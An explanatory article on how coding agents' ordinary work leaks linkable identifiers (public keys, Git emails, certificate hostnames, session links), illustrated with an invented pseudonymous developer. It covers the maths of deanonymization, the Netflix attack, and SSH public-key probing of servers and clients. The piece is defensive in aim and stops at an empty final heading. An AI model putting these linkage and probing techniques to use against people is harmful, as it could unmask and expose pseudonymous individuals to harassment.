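# How Coding Agents' Routine Actions Leak Identifiers That Link Accounts, Servers and People

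## What a linkable identifier is and why a coding agent's work produces them

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by running commands, editing files and using online services on a user's behalf. Examples include Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. As it works, an agent leaves behind keys on servers, email addresses in a project's history and hostnames in certificates. Most of these values don't give anyone access to anything, but many are linkable identifiers, meaning they are stable and distinctive enough to show that two records share an owner or origin. If one record carries a pseudonym and the other a legal name, anyone who finds both can connect the pseudonym to the name.

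An invented developer, Ines Talvik, will serve as the example. Under the name greywren she maintains a free program that finds hidden tracking apps on phones. Some of the people who installed those apps on a partner's phone are angry about it, so she keeps the project apart from her own name. One evening she asks a coding agent to set up a rented server, put a download page on it and publish the new release. The agent finishes in twenty minutes, everything works, and no password leaks. It leaves these traces:

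| Trace | How it got there | Who can see it | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | The agent logged in to the server with the key pair already on her laptop | The hosting company and anyone who administers the server | On her work account at a code-hosting site that publishes its users' public keys |
| Author email | She had set a separate author name for the project but no separate address, so Git used the laptop's default | Anyone who downloads the source code | On her allotment club's contact page, next to her name and town |
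| Hostname in a certificate | The agent requested one certificate for the download page and for a domain she already owned | Anyone, because certificate issuers enter certificates in public logs | On the site where her family keeps its photographs |
| Session link | The agent added the address of its work session to the release's commit message | Anyone who reads the message sees the address; the service decides who can open it | In a change the agent made during the same session to a project under her real name |

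A competent administrator in a hurry might also have left the first three of these traces, but only working through an agent produces the session link.

### What the agent does, and the tools it uses

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, until it completes a goal. A program called the harness sends the task description to the model. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, for instance to edit a file or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The harness carries out the request, in some configurations only after asking the user, then adds the result to the transcript and queries the model again. A command that the agent runs on a laptop normally has the same rights as one that the user types, so the agent can read the user's settings and log in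 with the user's stored keys unless someone has restricted its access.

Of those tools, SSH and Git matter most here. SSH lets a user log in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection and run commands there. Git keeps the history of a project's files as a series of saved steps called commits. Each commit holds the changes along with an author name, an email address, a time and a message. Developers copy whole histories, including this metadata, to each other and to hosting sites such as GitHub.

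SSH logins usually rely on a pair of mathematically related keys, generated by software on the user's machine. The private key stays secret and produces digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. Deriving the private key from a sound public key is impractical, so a user can safely leave the public key on a server and use a signature to prove at login that they hold the private key.

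Public keys can run to hundreds of characters, so people compare their fingerprints instead. A key's fingerprint is a hash of the key, a fixed-length value that is always the same for the same key. With the common SHA-256 hash, the fingerprint has 256 bits, and the chance that any two of *n* different keys share one is roughly *n*²/2²⁵⁷. For ten billion keys that is less than one in 10⁵⁷, so in practice two records with the same fingerprint refer to the same key.

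Two accounts or servers with the same key don't necessarily belong to the same person. Colleagues share keys, manufacturers copy one key onto many devices, and a faulty random number generator can produce the same key twice. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, a 2013 guide from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lists misattribution, or attributing one person's data to another, as a distinct privacy threat. It notes that misattribution can harm the wrongly identified person's reputation or finances.

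### Secrets and linkable identifiers

A secret, such as a password or a private key, grants access to whoever holds it. Developers have decent defences against publishing one by accident. Secret scanners search code for strings that look like passwords, access tokens or private keys, and some hosting sites refuse uploads that contain them. A scanner run over Ines's release would correctly report nothing, because her public key is meant to be shared.

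The remedies differ too. Had the agent published the server's password, Ines could have changed it and made the leaked one useless, although an intruder would have kept anything already taken. Replacing her key pair helps much less, because if somebody has already copied the old public key from both the server and her work account, the two copies still match. Similarly, she can rewrite her own copy of a Git history and ask the hosting site to drop the old one, but she can't delete the copies on other people's machines. Even the ordinary settings don't change past work. According to VelvetShark, a personal site with instructions for removing Claude Code's credit line from commits, the change applies to new commits and earlier ones keep the line.

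A leaked password tends to become less useful over time, because people change passwords and shut servers down, while a published identifier can become more revealing years later, when a second record appears. If the allotment club hadn't put its contact page online until the following spring, Ines's commit would have been harmless until then.

This kind of identifier also differs from a quasi-identifier, an attribute that many people share and that helps to pick someone out only in combination with others. Wang's example in *Network Harms* (2024) is a birthday, which millions of people may share, though far fewer of them also own a dog, drive a red car and have two children. A time zone in a commit is a quasi-identifier, whereas a key fingerprint can pick someone out on its own if the observer has a second record to compare it with.

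### From a match to a harm

Linkage is inferring that two records, accounts or machines belong to the same person or organisation. Matching the key on greywren's server to the key on a work account is linkage, even if the work account shows only a nickname. Deanonymization is linkage that ends at a real-world identity, as when the email address leads to the club page and the name Ines Talvik. Targeting is choosing a person or machine to attack, surveil or harass because of what linkage revealed. A stalker might write to Talvik's employer. A criminal who wants to slip malware into her program might attack the home server after learning from the certificate that it belongs to the maintainer.

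How easily any of this happens depends on what information the observer already has. The IETF guide defines unlinkability as an observer's inability, *within a particular set of information*, to tell whether two items are related. So nobody can tell from Ines's email address alone whether publishing it is safe, because that depends on a club page the agent has never opened.

Aggregation harm is harm that arises from combining disclosures, none of which would cause it alone. The idea owes most to Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University. His first book on the subject, *The Digital Person* (2004), compared aggregation to a Seurat painting, in which separate dots form a picture, as he recalled in a retrospective for his training company, TeachPrivacy (2024). *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2006) lists aggregation among the privacy problems that come from processing information,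 as distinct from collecting or spreading it. The clearest example is in *Why Privacy Matters Even if You Have 'Nothing to Hide'* (Solove, 2011). Buying a book about cancer shows an interest in the disease, and people buy wigs for many reasons, but someone who sees both purchases can infer that the buyer is having chemotherapy. Throughout this work, Solove argues against what he calls the "secrecy paradigm", the view that information stops being private once it has been exposed to the public at all. Most American courts have followed that view, but *Against Privacy Essentialism* (Solove, 2026) cites two Supreme Court decisions that did not. In *Reporters Committee*, the Court found a privacy interest in a compiled criminal record even though its parts might be available in courthouse files around the country. In *Carpenter* (2018), it extended constitutional protection to long-term records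 of a person's movements in public.

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, set out her theory of contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) as an answer to surveillance in public places. The theory treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information and gives secrecy no special standing. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes (with consent, in confidence, under a warrant). Each social setting has norms that fix these values, and a flow that departs from them is presumed to be a violation. It may still be justified once someone has weighed the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes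 of the setting. Sending Ines's public key to a server so that she can log in fits its setting. But if a stranger copies the same key into a searchable collection to unmask pseudonymous developers, the recipient and the transmission principle have both changed, and the fact that the key was already public does not justify the new use.

Contextual integrity, however, seems to handle key fingerprints poorly. Nissenbaum concedes that her theory struggles with data primitives, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click or a bare pair of GPS coordinates. People don't know what a string of 43 characters is, so they have no expectations about it as they do about medical records. Problems arise further up what Nissenbaum describes as a data chain, where analysts infer more meaningful facts from less meaningful ones. She says an inferred fact needs its own assessment, even though companies often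 assume they may use whatever they infer from raw data they held legitimately. That assessment can justify tighter limits on the raw data as well. Her precedent is the US Social Security number, whose circulation Americans moved to restrict once its role in identity fraud became clear. The parallel is imperfect, since fraudsters could exploit that number partly because institutions accepted it as proof of identity, and nobody can log in with a public key alone. But it still shows that people can learn to treat a meaningless string with care once they know what others can do with it.

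### What agents change

Apart from the session link, Ines could have made all of these mistakes by hand, and developers made them long before agents existed. An agent changes how often they happen and how likely anyone is to notice.

A coding agent works under whatever identity is already configured on the machine. DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*, a guide from a software-deployment company, explains that Claude Code runs the user's own copy of Git and follows their Git settings file, which usually contains their default name and email address. The agent's own settings can also carry over between projects. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code, says in its documentation that a settings file in the user's home directory applies to every project on that machine. If someone uses the same machine for a day job and a pseudonymous project, both start with the same defaults.

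Agents also tend to have more authority than the job needs. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that work with databases, documents and other data, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) give this as one reason why checking an agent's final answer no longer protects anyone. They also cite intermediate steps that the user never sees and memory that persists between sessions. Of the risks they catalogue, the least protected against are leakage through composition, where separate pieces combine into something sensitive, and inference across sessions. The survey mostly concerns confidential records, but Ines's case has the same structure. Each command was within the agent's permissions, and no single output contained anything a filter would have stopped.

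An agent's work may also get little review. Robbes and colleagues describe agents that work in the background and users who set the harness to accept every action automatically. Some agents commit their work and open a request to merge it without further help. A developer who checks the result will probably read the changed code and run the program. The email address in the commit header and the second hostname in the certificate are easy to miss, and the release may be public by the time anyone looks.

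Robbes and colleagues estimate that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the 128,018 GitHub projects in their sample had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. They looked for visible traces such as configuration files and co-author lines, which users can switch off, so they will have missed some use. They did not measure how often people's identifiers were exposed, and the claim that agents raise that rate remains an inference from how agents work. In the commit format they describe as more common, the user is the main author and the agent is a co-author, so the commit shows the agent's involvement next to the user's name and email address.

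The session link is the one trace in Ines's case that exists only because of agents. Vendors added it for good reasons, since it lets a reviewer, or an auditor much later, find out why the agent made a change. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each commit from the Copilot coding agent would carry a permanent link to its session logs in a commit trailer (a structured line at the end of the message). The commit also names the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code adds a similar link to commits from its web sessions and from remotely controlled sessions. Anthropic has since introduced a setting that leaves the link out, but Ines would have had to know about it before the agent made its first commit.

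## How separate traces add up to an identity

The email address in Ines's commit and one other record, the allotment club's contact page, were enough to reveal her name. Most traces are weaker. A time zone or an unusual choice of software fits thousands of developers, so an observer has to combine several traces to narrow the possible owners to a few. The arithmetic is simple, but people often get it wrong by counting related traits as separate evidence.

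### Counting in bits

If a fraction *p* of people have some attribute, learning that an unknown person has it gives −log₂ *p* bits of information. Each bit halves the number of people it could be. In a primer, EFF, a digital-rights group, calculates that learning someone's star sign gives 3.58 bits (1 person in 12) and learning their birthday gives 8.51 bits (1 in 365). Singling out one person among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion, so singling out one person in the world takes 32.9 bits.

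The amount of identifying information disclosed depends on the particular value as well as the kind of attribute. EFF calculated that a Beverly Hills ZIP code with 21,733 residents reveals 18.2 bits, and a Louisville one with 452 residents reveals 23.8. Averages hide these differences. In an example from the Low Entropy blog post *Entropy and Privacy Analysis*, 99 people belong to one group and a single person to another. Revealing everyone's group discloses 0.08 bits per person on average, but it discloses 6.64 bits about the person alone in the second group, enough to identify them fully.

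The people who remain possible owners of a record, given what an observer knows, form its anonymity set. Suppose someone wants to find greywren's other account on a code-hosting site with 180 million accounts. (GitHub is about that size, with more than 180 million users according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025), an article on the company's annual report.) Greywren's commits and messages show four traits, with invented frequencies:

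| Trait | Share of accounts | Bits | Strangers expected to match so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time zone | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 9,000,000 |
| Jokes about growing vegetables | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | 18,000 |
| A rare build tool | 1 in 2,000 | 11.0 | 9 |
| Writes "organize" but "colour" | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 0.18 |

Three traits leave about nine candidates besides greywren's own account. Adding the fourth lowers the expected number of matching strangers to 0.18, so there is roughly a one-in-six chance that even one stranger matches. The four traits together carry 29.9 bits. Singling out one person in the world takes about 33, but greywren is already known to use the site, so the traits only need to pick out one of its 180 million accounts, which takes 27.4.

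### When traits go together

Multiplying the frequencies is valid only if the traits are independent, meaning that having one makes a person no more or less likely to have another. Suppose the second trait had been comments written in Estonian, also found in 1 account in 500. Almost everyone who writes comments in Estonian might also be in greywren's time zone. The time zone would then rule out almost no one, and the first three traits would leave about 180 candidates instead of nine.

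The correct method is to measure how common each new trait is among the people who still match. In EFF's example, a person is already known to have been born in December. Ten of the month's 31 days fall under Capricorn, so learning that this person is a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits instead of the usual 3.58. If the exact birthday is already known, the star sign adds nothing.

Dependence between traits can also make a person easier to find. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community. Most people in the United States are under 65, but fewer than 12 residents of that ZIP code were. An agent that knows only how common each trait is in general can therefore overestimate or underestimate how many people share a combination of traits, and it will rarely have figures for the combination itself.

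Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave names alongside ZIP codes, birth dates and genders. Many states were distributing hospital records that had the names removed but kept the same three fields next to a diagnosis, so comparing the two kinds of records could identify some patients. Her paper's famous estimate, based on summaries of the 1990 census, was that ZIP code, gender and full date of birth together were likely to be unique for 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. With the town in place of the ZIP code the figure was 53%, and with the county it was 18%.

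The 87% is an estimate from a rule of thumb. The census summaries gave ages in bands, so Sweeney compared the number of residents in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and gender. For ages 19 to 24, there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as likely unique. If it had more, she counted none. But if 4,380 people were distributed at random among 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them would have a combination that no one else shared.

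Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, instead calculated how many people would have a different birth date from every neighbour of the same age and gender, assuming that births are spread evenly over the year. The result was 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap between these results and Sweeney's figure, but suspected the coarser 1990 data. Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule probably accounts for part of it.

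The 63% figure is lower than a simple sum of bits suggests. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook adds up 29.7 bits for the three attributes but acknowledges assuming independence several times. Singling out one person in the US population takes fewer than 29 bits, so by that sum the three attributes could plausibly identify everyone. But people are not spread evenly across ages and places, and Hayes (2014) points out that those in large age groups and populous areas are harder to identify. Golle found that people were hardest to identify in college towns and on a military base.

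Sharing the same details with a few other people isn't much protection, though, because somebody who wants to harass one of five people can write to all five. Golle found that county, gender and full birth date made only 14.8% of Americans unique, but put 43.6% in a group of five or fewer.

### How likely a match is to be right

Suppose the observer finds that an account in the name of Ines Talvik has all four of greywren's traits. The probability that a random stranger's account would have all four is one in a billion, but the chance of error is higher because the coincidence could occur in any of 180 million accounts.

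Bayes' theorem combines the two numbers. Before the observer looks at any traits, the odds that a given account is greywren's are 1 to 180 million. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the accounts share an owner, divided by its probability if they don't. If greywren's other account would certainly show all four traits, the ratio is one billion. So:

odds after the evidence = (1 / 180,000,000) × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 5.6 to 1

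That is a probability of 5.6/6.6, or about 85%. The remaining 15% is the chance that Ines is a stranger who happens to grow vegetables and use the same build tool. An observer who checked all the other accounts and found no second match could be more certain.

Those prior odds also apply only if greywren has another account on the site. If the chance of that is only 10%, the same four traits give a probability of 36%.

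Systems that match people in bulk face the same problem. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, express it as a formula for precision, the share of claimed matches that are right:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*F* + (1 − π)*A*)

Here π is the share of the people sought who are among the candidates. Of those people, the system matches a share *T* correctly and a share *F* to somebody else. *A* is the share of absent people for whom it names someone anyway. With invented rates of 50% for *T*, 2% for *F* and 1% for *A*, precision is 96% if everyone sought is among the candidates, but only 33% if one in a hundred is. An attacker can raise precision by accepting only the strongest matches, but will then miss more of the true ones.

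### The Netflix attack

The best-known demonstration that weak traces can add up to an identity used film ratings. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the names, and it told customers that they probably couldn't reliably identify even their own ratings, because it had altered some data and published only a sample.

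In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an adversary would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their algorithm compares the few ratings the adversary knows with each record in the dataset and adds up the similarities to give the record a score. A film that *n* subscribers have rated gets a weight of 1/log *n*, so agreement on an obscure film counts for more than agreement on a blockbuster. The algorithm accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores.

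That last condition guards against false matches, which were a serious possibility because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers. To test this, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and reran the algorithm, which reported no match with high probability.

"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" simulated an adversary's knowledge by taking ratings from Netflix subscribers' records and adding errors. Eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, with dates off by up to 14 days, were enough to identify 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days identified 68%. For the other 32%, the adversary needed only about 3 more bits of information, compared with 19 bits at the start. Dates helped a lot, but even without them, an adversary who knew six out of eight films outside the 500 most popular could identify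 84% of subscribers.

The test with outside information was much smaller. Narayanan and Shmatikov used the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and found two strong matches. The top records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next best, while the gap for nearly all the other users was no more than 2. They could not confirm either match and presented the result as a proof of concept that did not show how many IMDb users could be found this way. One of the matched records included ratings of political and religious films that the IMDb user had not rated publicly.

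Their paper also explains why so few facts suffice. Suppose each wrong record matches less than half of the entries in the target's record. If the adversary knows *m* entries chosen at random from the target's record, the probability that a given wrong record matches them all is below (1/2)^*m*. Among *N* records, the probability that any wrong one matches them all is therefore below *N*/2^*m*. To push that below 1%, the adversary needs 26 entries for the Netflix dataset and only nine more, 35, for a collection of 180 million records, which is 375 times larger.

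The proof doesn't require films to be independent of each other, because the randomness is in which entries the adversary knows. In practice, two to eight ratings were enough because most subscribers' records were less than half similar to any other in the dataset. Developers' traces may not be as varied as film histories, and an observer who reads commits doesn't get a random selection of facts, so the Netflix percentages don't apply directly. The method is still applicable, and using it no longer takes a specialist. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent working with two ratings and pools of 1,000 subscribers found 79.2% of its targets, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method.

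### When one key is enough, and when it misleads

An observer who finds a matching key fingerprint doesn't need to collect other traces, because properly generated keys practically never match by coincidence. The same key could still have reached both places in some other way.

A key can stop being unique when the system that holds it is copied. A machine image is a saved copy of a complete system, from which people start new servers. If its maker left a key pair inside, every server started from the image has the same keys until somebody replaces them. If 400 unrelated people use the image, a match on its key shows that two servers came from the same image but gives very little information about who runs them. The key has become a quasi-identifier with an anonymity set of 400.

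Faulty random number generators can also give unrelated devices the same key. A key may be hundreds of characters long and still be one of relatively few possibilities. If a generator can produce just 32,768 different keys, the chance that at least two devices share one passes 50% at about 213 devices. Nobody has copied a key, and neither owner would have any reason to suspect that a stranger has the same one.

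The third exception is a false trace that someone plants deliberately. Anyone can copy Ines's public key from her work account and add it to the list of keys allowed to log in to their own server. The entry shows only that the server's administrator would let her in, not that she uses the server. A successful login is better evidence, because it requires the private key. Names are even easier to plant, since Git accepts whatever author name and email address a user types. Somebody who wanted to embarrass Ines could publish malicious code with her details in every commit.

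An observer can often rule these explanations out by checking how widely a key appears and whether anyone has used it. A key on two machines and one personal account, with a recent login, is strong evidence of a common owner, while one on 3,000 machines in 40 countries more likely came from an image or a product.

### One link joins everything on both sides

When an observer tries to match two records, each is usually already linked to others. Records can be treated as points in a graph, with each inferred link as a line between two of them. Any records that an observer can connect by following lines form a cluster.

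Suppose greywren's cluster contains five records, including a code repository, a forum account and the download server. Ines Talvik's contains seven, including her work account, the club page and the family photographs. The observer can already connect 10 pairs of records in the first cluster and 21 in the second. Then the agent publishes a commit containing Talvik's email address. That single link merges the two clusters, and an angry forum user can now get from a bug report to pictures of her house. The merged cluster has twelve records and 66 pairs. The 35 new pairs each combine one of greywren's five records with one of Talvik's seven, and most have nothing to do with email.

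If each side had held a single record, the same email address would have created only one new pair. The harm from a disclosure therefore depends on how much is already public on each side. Counting pairs is a crude measure, because one pair that links a home address to the pseudonym of someone with enemies can matter more than the other 34.

Linking traces also exposes later activity. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once someone has tied a subscriber's film history to her name, a new pseudonym won't protect her if she uses it to discuss the same films in any detail. Similarly, anything greywren publishes after the merger joins a cluster that already contains a legal name.

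A second link between the same two clusters creates no new pairs, but it can settle a doubtful case. One more independent trait that 1 stranger in 20 shares would raise the match described above from 85% to 99%. A second link also makes the merger harder to undo. If Ines persuaded the club to take down its page, the key on the server would still lead to her work account.

Errors spread in the same way. If a chain has three links, each 85% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chain is only 61% likely to be entirely correct. If the link between the two clusters is false, all 35 new pairs are false. Some other vegetable grower would then appear to be the author of greywren's program and would get the messages meant for greywren.

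## What an SSH login reveals about the user and the server

Only the hosting company and the server's administrators can read the file on greywren's server that contains Ines's public key. An outsider can still find out whether the key is there, because anyone can check whether an SSH server would accept a given key. Ines's laptop can also leak information to a server when it logs in, because it may offer her keys for other accounts. Both leaks come from the order in which the two machines exchange messages.

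### The login, message by message

The SSH client on the user's machine first sets up an encrypted connection to the server. The server proves its identity with its host key, and the two sides compute a session identifier that is unique to the connection. An eavesdropper on the network can't read what follows, so the login leaks only what the client and server learn about each other.

Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol*, specify the rest. A login by public key takes up to four messages:

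1. The client sends a query containing a username, a public key and a flag set to "false", which means that no signature is attached.
2. The server checks whether that key may log in under that username. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, normally looks in a file called authorized_keys. If the key isn't there, the server returns a failure message and the client can try another key. If it is, the server returns an acknowledgement that repeats the key.
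3. The client sends the request again with the flag set to "true" and a signature made with the private key. The signature also covers the session identifier, so a dishonest server can't reuse it to log in somewhere else.
4. The server checks the key and the signature, then lets the user in or asks for a further proof of identity.

The first two messages are optional, since the standard allows a client to sign straight away, but they save effort. Many people protect their private keys with a passphrase, and without the query someone with five keys might have to type five passphrases to find the key that works. The query also avoids unnecessary signing, which was slow when the protocol was designed, though modern elliptic-curve signatures are far faster.

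Anyone with a copy of a public key can ask an SSH server whether it would accept that key for login, because the query contains nothing secret. The server answers before the client proves that it holds the matching private key.

### What the server learns about the client

By default, a client offers every key it is able to sign with. As Valsorda, in *ssh whoami.filippo.io*, explains, that means the keys stored under standard names on the user's machine and any held by ssh-agent, a helper program that keeps keys ready for use. (Despite its name, ssh-agent has nothing to do with AI.)

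Since 2015, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda has run a public demonstration of how an SSH login can reveal who the user is. Anyone can connect to whoami.filippo.io with an ordinary SSH client, and the server often displays their GitHub username. It finds the username by comparing each key the client offers with a table of GitHub users' keys.

He could build that table because GitHub publishes the public keys its users register for logging in. GitLab does the same. Ben Cox, who collected the first version of the data, describes GitHub's feature in *auditing github users keys* as useful for debugging and for giving someone an account on a server. For a later update, Valsorda went through all of GitHub's users, then about 97.6 million, in less than a couple of weeks. The finished table took up less than 400 MB. Somorovsky, Schwenk and colleagues (2025) also gathered keys from such sites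 for *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, because internet scans can find servers but not clients.

An ordinary server receives fewer keys than Valsorda's, because the client stops offering them once the server accepts one. But an operator who wants to see them all can set the server to reject each in turn. *Practical Privacy-Preserving Authentication for SSH* (Roy, Lyakhov and colleagues, 2022) notes that an OpenSSH server disconnects a client after six failed attempts by default and counts each rejected key as one. That limit protects the server from guessing, but it doesn't protect the client, because the operator can raise it.

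This can link two accounts even when their keys are different. Suppose Ines had registered one key for her work account and another for greywren's. If her laptop offers both during one connection, the server's operator learns that the same client holds both. The operator can then look up the keys on GitHub to find the two usernames, which connects greywren to Talvik.

If Ines has one key on her laptop and another on her desktop, even a login that offers only the right key shows the server which machine she is using. If several people share an account to stay anonymous, the server can tell them apart by their keys. Roy and colleagues also point out that the signature is lasting evidence. The server can show it to a third party, who can check that the holder of that private key connected.

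### What an outsider learns about the server

*Catch-22* (Munteanu, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2025) traces the first description of the opposite leak to a 2016 blog post by Chris Siebenmann, who called SSH keys a potential information leak. Golubin (2019), in *Public SSH keys can leak your private infrastructure*, explained that because GitHub publishes millions of keys, someone who wants to attack a company can take its developers' keys and look for servers that accept them. They may find machines the company never advertised and servers that belong to its consulting clients.

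Ayer (2023) released *whoarethey*, a small program that demonstrates the leak, and described three ways to use it. Someone who suspects that a server belongs to a particular GitHub user can confirm it with that user's keys. Someone who wants to find all of a person's servers can test that person's keys at every address in IPv4, the older and smaller of the internet's two address systems. Someone who wants to identify a server's unknown owner can try everybody's keys until one matches.

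These uses require very different amounts of work. Confirming a suspicion takes a handful of queries. Golubin thought that some attackers could check all IPv4 addresses in a few days. Ayer wasn't sure that the third use was practical, and the arithmetic supports that doubt. If each of 97.6 million users had one key and the server allowed six tries per connection, testing every key against one username on one server would take more than 16 million connections.

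The username matters because the server's response applies only to a specific combination of key and account name. Logging in under an unusual name therefore gives some protection, but many servers use a standard one such as root, the administrator's account on Unix-like systems.

This leak worried Ayer more than Valsorda's demonstration did. He connected only to servers whose operators already knew who he was, so he had little to fear from a server that collected keys. But he also had accounts on a few servers that outsiders could not otherwise link to him, and he was unpleasantly surprised that a stranger could discover those accounts just by querying the servers.

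### A search of the whole internet

Munteanu and colleagues used the same test to look for servers that had been broken into. An intruder often adds their own public key to a server's list of accepted keys so they can return without a password. Bitdefender, a security company, supplied 52 such keys from its investigations, malware and honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers). The researchers had only the public keys, so they could check whether a server accepted them but couldn't log in.

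They first tried the method on several versions of four SSH server programs, then on two networks whose operators had agreed to take part. The team members who ran the second test didn't know which machines held the keys. From April to July 2024, the team queried the wider internet on the standard SSH port and the most common alternative. They asked about each key under three usernames (root, admin and udatabase), which covered 83% of the break-ins in Bitdefender's data. About 16.9 million hosts gave usable answers, and another 8.3 million returned errors or timed out.

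Some servers accept, or appear to accept, any key that a client offers. The researchers therefore generated new "canary" keys that nobody could have installed and offered one to each host before trying the attackers' keys. They excluded the roughly 0.2% of hosts that accepted the canary. The canary had to be the same type as the attackers' keys being tested, because some servers accept every key of one type and treat other types normally.

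Munteanu and colleagues found attackers' keys on more than 21,700 systems in 144 countries. Most of the 52 keys they looked for were on at least one system, but one key accounted for 16,535 of the 22,938 findings on the standard port. A core router at a leading internet provider in central Europe accepted that key.

In a later article, also titled *Catch-22*, Munteanu, Fiebig and colleagues (2025) give the total as more than 16,000 servers. They don't explain the difference, but the earlier paper's larger figure counts network addresses (21,061 IPv4 and 163 IPv6 on the standard port, plus 480 on the other), and one server can have several. The article probably counts host keys instead, since the researchers found 16,753 different ones on the standard port. This may slightly undercount the machines, because some manufacturers ship many devices with the same host key.

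The researchers reported their findings to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that warns network operators about security problems, and to CERT-Bund, the German government's computer emergency team. Follow-up scans found fewer compromised machines. CERT-Bund had already contacted the researchers because it mistook their scan for an attack from a hacked computer. These queries look the same as ordinary break-in attempts in a server's logs, so an administrator who sees one among thousands of password guesses has no obvious reason to suspect that someone is trying to identify the server's owner.

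Intruders could evade the search by making a new key for every machine, but Munteanu and colleagues argue that managing thousands of keys is too much trouble. Developers have a similar reason to reuse theirs. The search works the same way for anyone's key, so a method that can find an intruder's key on a stranger's router could also find Ines's on greywren's server.

### What an accepted key leaves open

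A server that accepts Ines's key may not belong to her. Most of the machines that the Catch-22 study flagged accepted an intruder's key. An administrator may also have added the key without asking its owner, as Ayer could with Valsorda's. Even if the key's owner agreed, they may be a contractor or a former colleague who has never logged in.

A positive answer can also come from a service with many users. Several attackers' keys seemed to be installed on servers of gitee.com, a Chinese code-hosting site, under all three usernames. Munteanu and colleagues concluded that nobody had hacked the site. Its servers probably recognise any key that a user has registered, so the positive answers most likely meant that the attackers kept their code there.

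The team then tested the 52 keys against GitHub, which handles logins in a similar way, and found that five were registered there. Two were associated with "Jia Tan", the persona involved in planting a backdoor in the widely used XZ software. GitHub had disabled that account without removing its keys, so they could still be linked to it.

A true match can be hard to interpret. The researchers found another key at several European hosting companies and in networks associated with a Middle Eastern state that censors the internet tightly. Many of the machines at the European companies appeared to help people get around censorship. The key's owner might have been running a genuine service of this kind. A state might also have broken into such a service or set the machines up as a trap for its own citizens, or a third party might have been involved. The match strongly suggested that the machines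 were connected, but the researchers couldn't tell from the key whether the operator was helping users or informing on them.

A negative answer is even weaker evidence, because the key may work under a username that nobody tried, or the server may refuse an older signature method that the client used. The Catch-22 scanner had to repeat some queries with a newer method because of such refusals.

### Why OpenSSH has not changed it

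According to Roy and colleagues, OpenSSH's source code has contained a comment acknowledging the second leak since May 2002. Patulea (2026), in *SSHamble pubkey-hunt defense?*, quotes the comment, in which the developers note that the reply lets anyone with a valid public key test whether a user may log in. They then ask, "is this an issue?"

In 2021 a contributor named Manfred Kaiser proposed that servers should answer only requests that include a signature. The developers replied that the existing behaviour was intended. By then the leak was listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2016-20012. OSV's *CVE-2016-20012* (2021) rates its severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10, and notes that the vendor doesn't recognise it as a vulnerability. GCVE's *CVE-2016-20012* marks the entry as disputed. Red Hat's *CVE-2016-20012 openssh* (2022) describes exploitation as unlikely and lists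 no available fix from OpenSSH.

The entry also cites a message by OpenSSH developer Damien Miller about a related leak, in which a server's behaviour reveals whether a *username* exists (OpenSSH, 2018). Miller called this a partial disclosure of non-sensitive information. An attacker can't list the accounts and has to guess usernames, and each guess requires a new connection and a cryptographic exchange. Miller also thought that trying to hide such differences in behaviour was "a losing battle", because the server relies on other parts of the operating system that were never designed to behave identically for real and invented users.

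These arguments are weaker for keys. The effort per guess matters to someone who must make thousands of guesses at each server, but someone who suspects Ines and already has her key needs only one. Whether the answer is sensitive depends on who runs the server and who is asking. The answer usually isn't sensitive for a company's public web server, but for greywren's server it is the fact Ines wants to hide. The developers are still right that the query has a purpose, and removing it would inconvenience many people who have nothing to hide.

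The CVE entry lists OpenSSH "through 8.7" as affected, which can mislead readers because 8.7 was simply the newest version when the entry appeared. Later versions still answer the query. Patulea found the same code in version 10.2p1 in May 2026. No change to it appears in the August notes for version 10.5 (Miller, 2026, in *Announce*), the security changes listed in October for version 10.6 (OpenSSH, 2026), or the notes for 10.6p2 reproduced in November (Hansteen, 2026, in *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released*).

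### The proposed fixes and their costs

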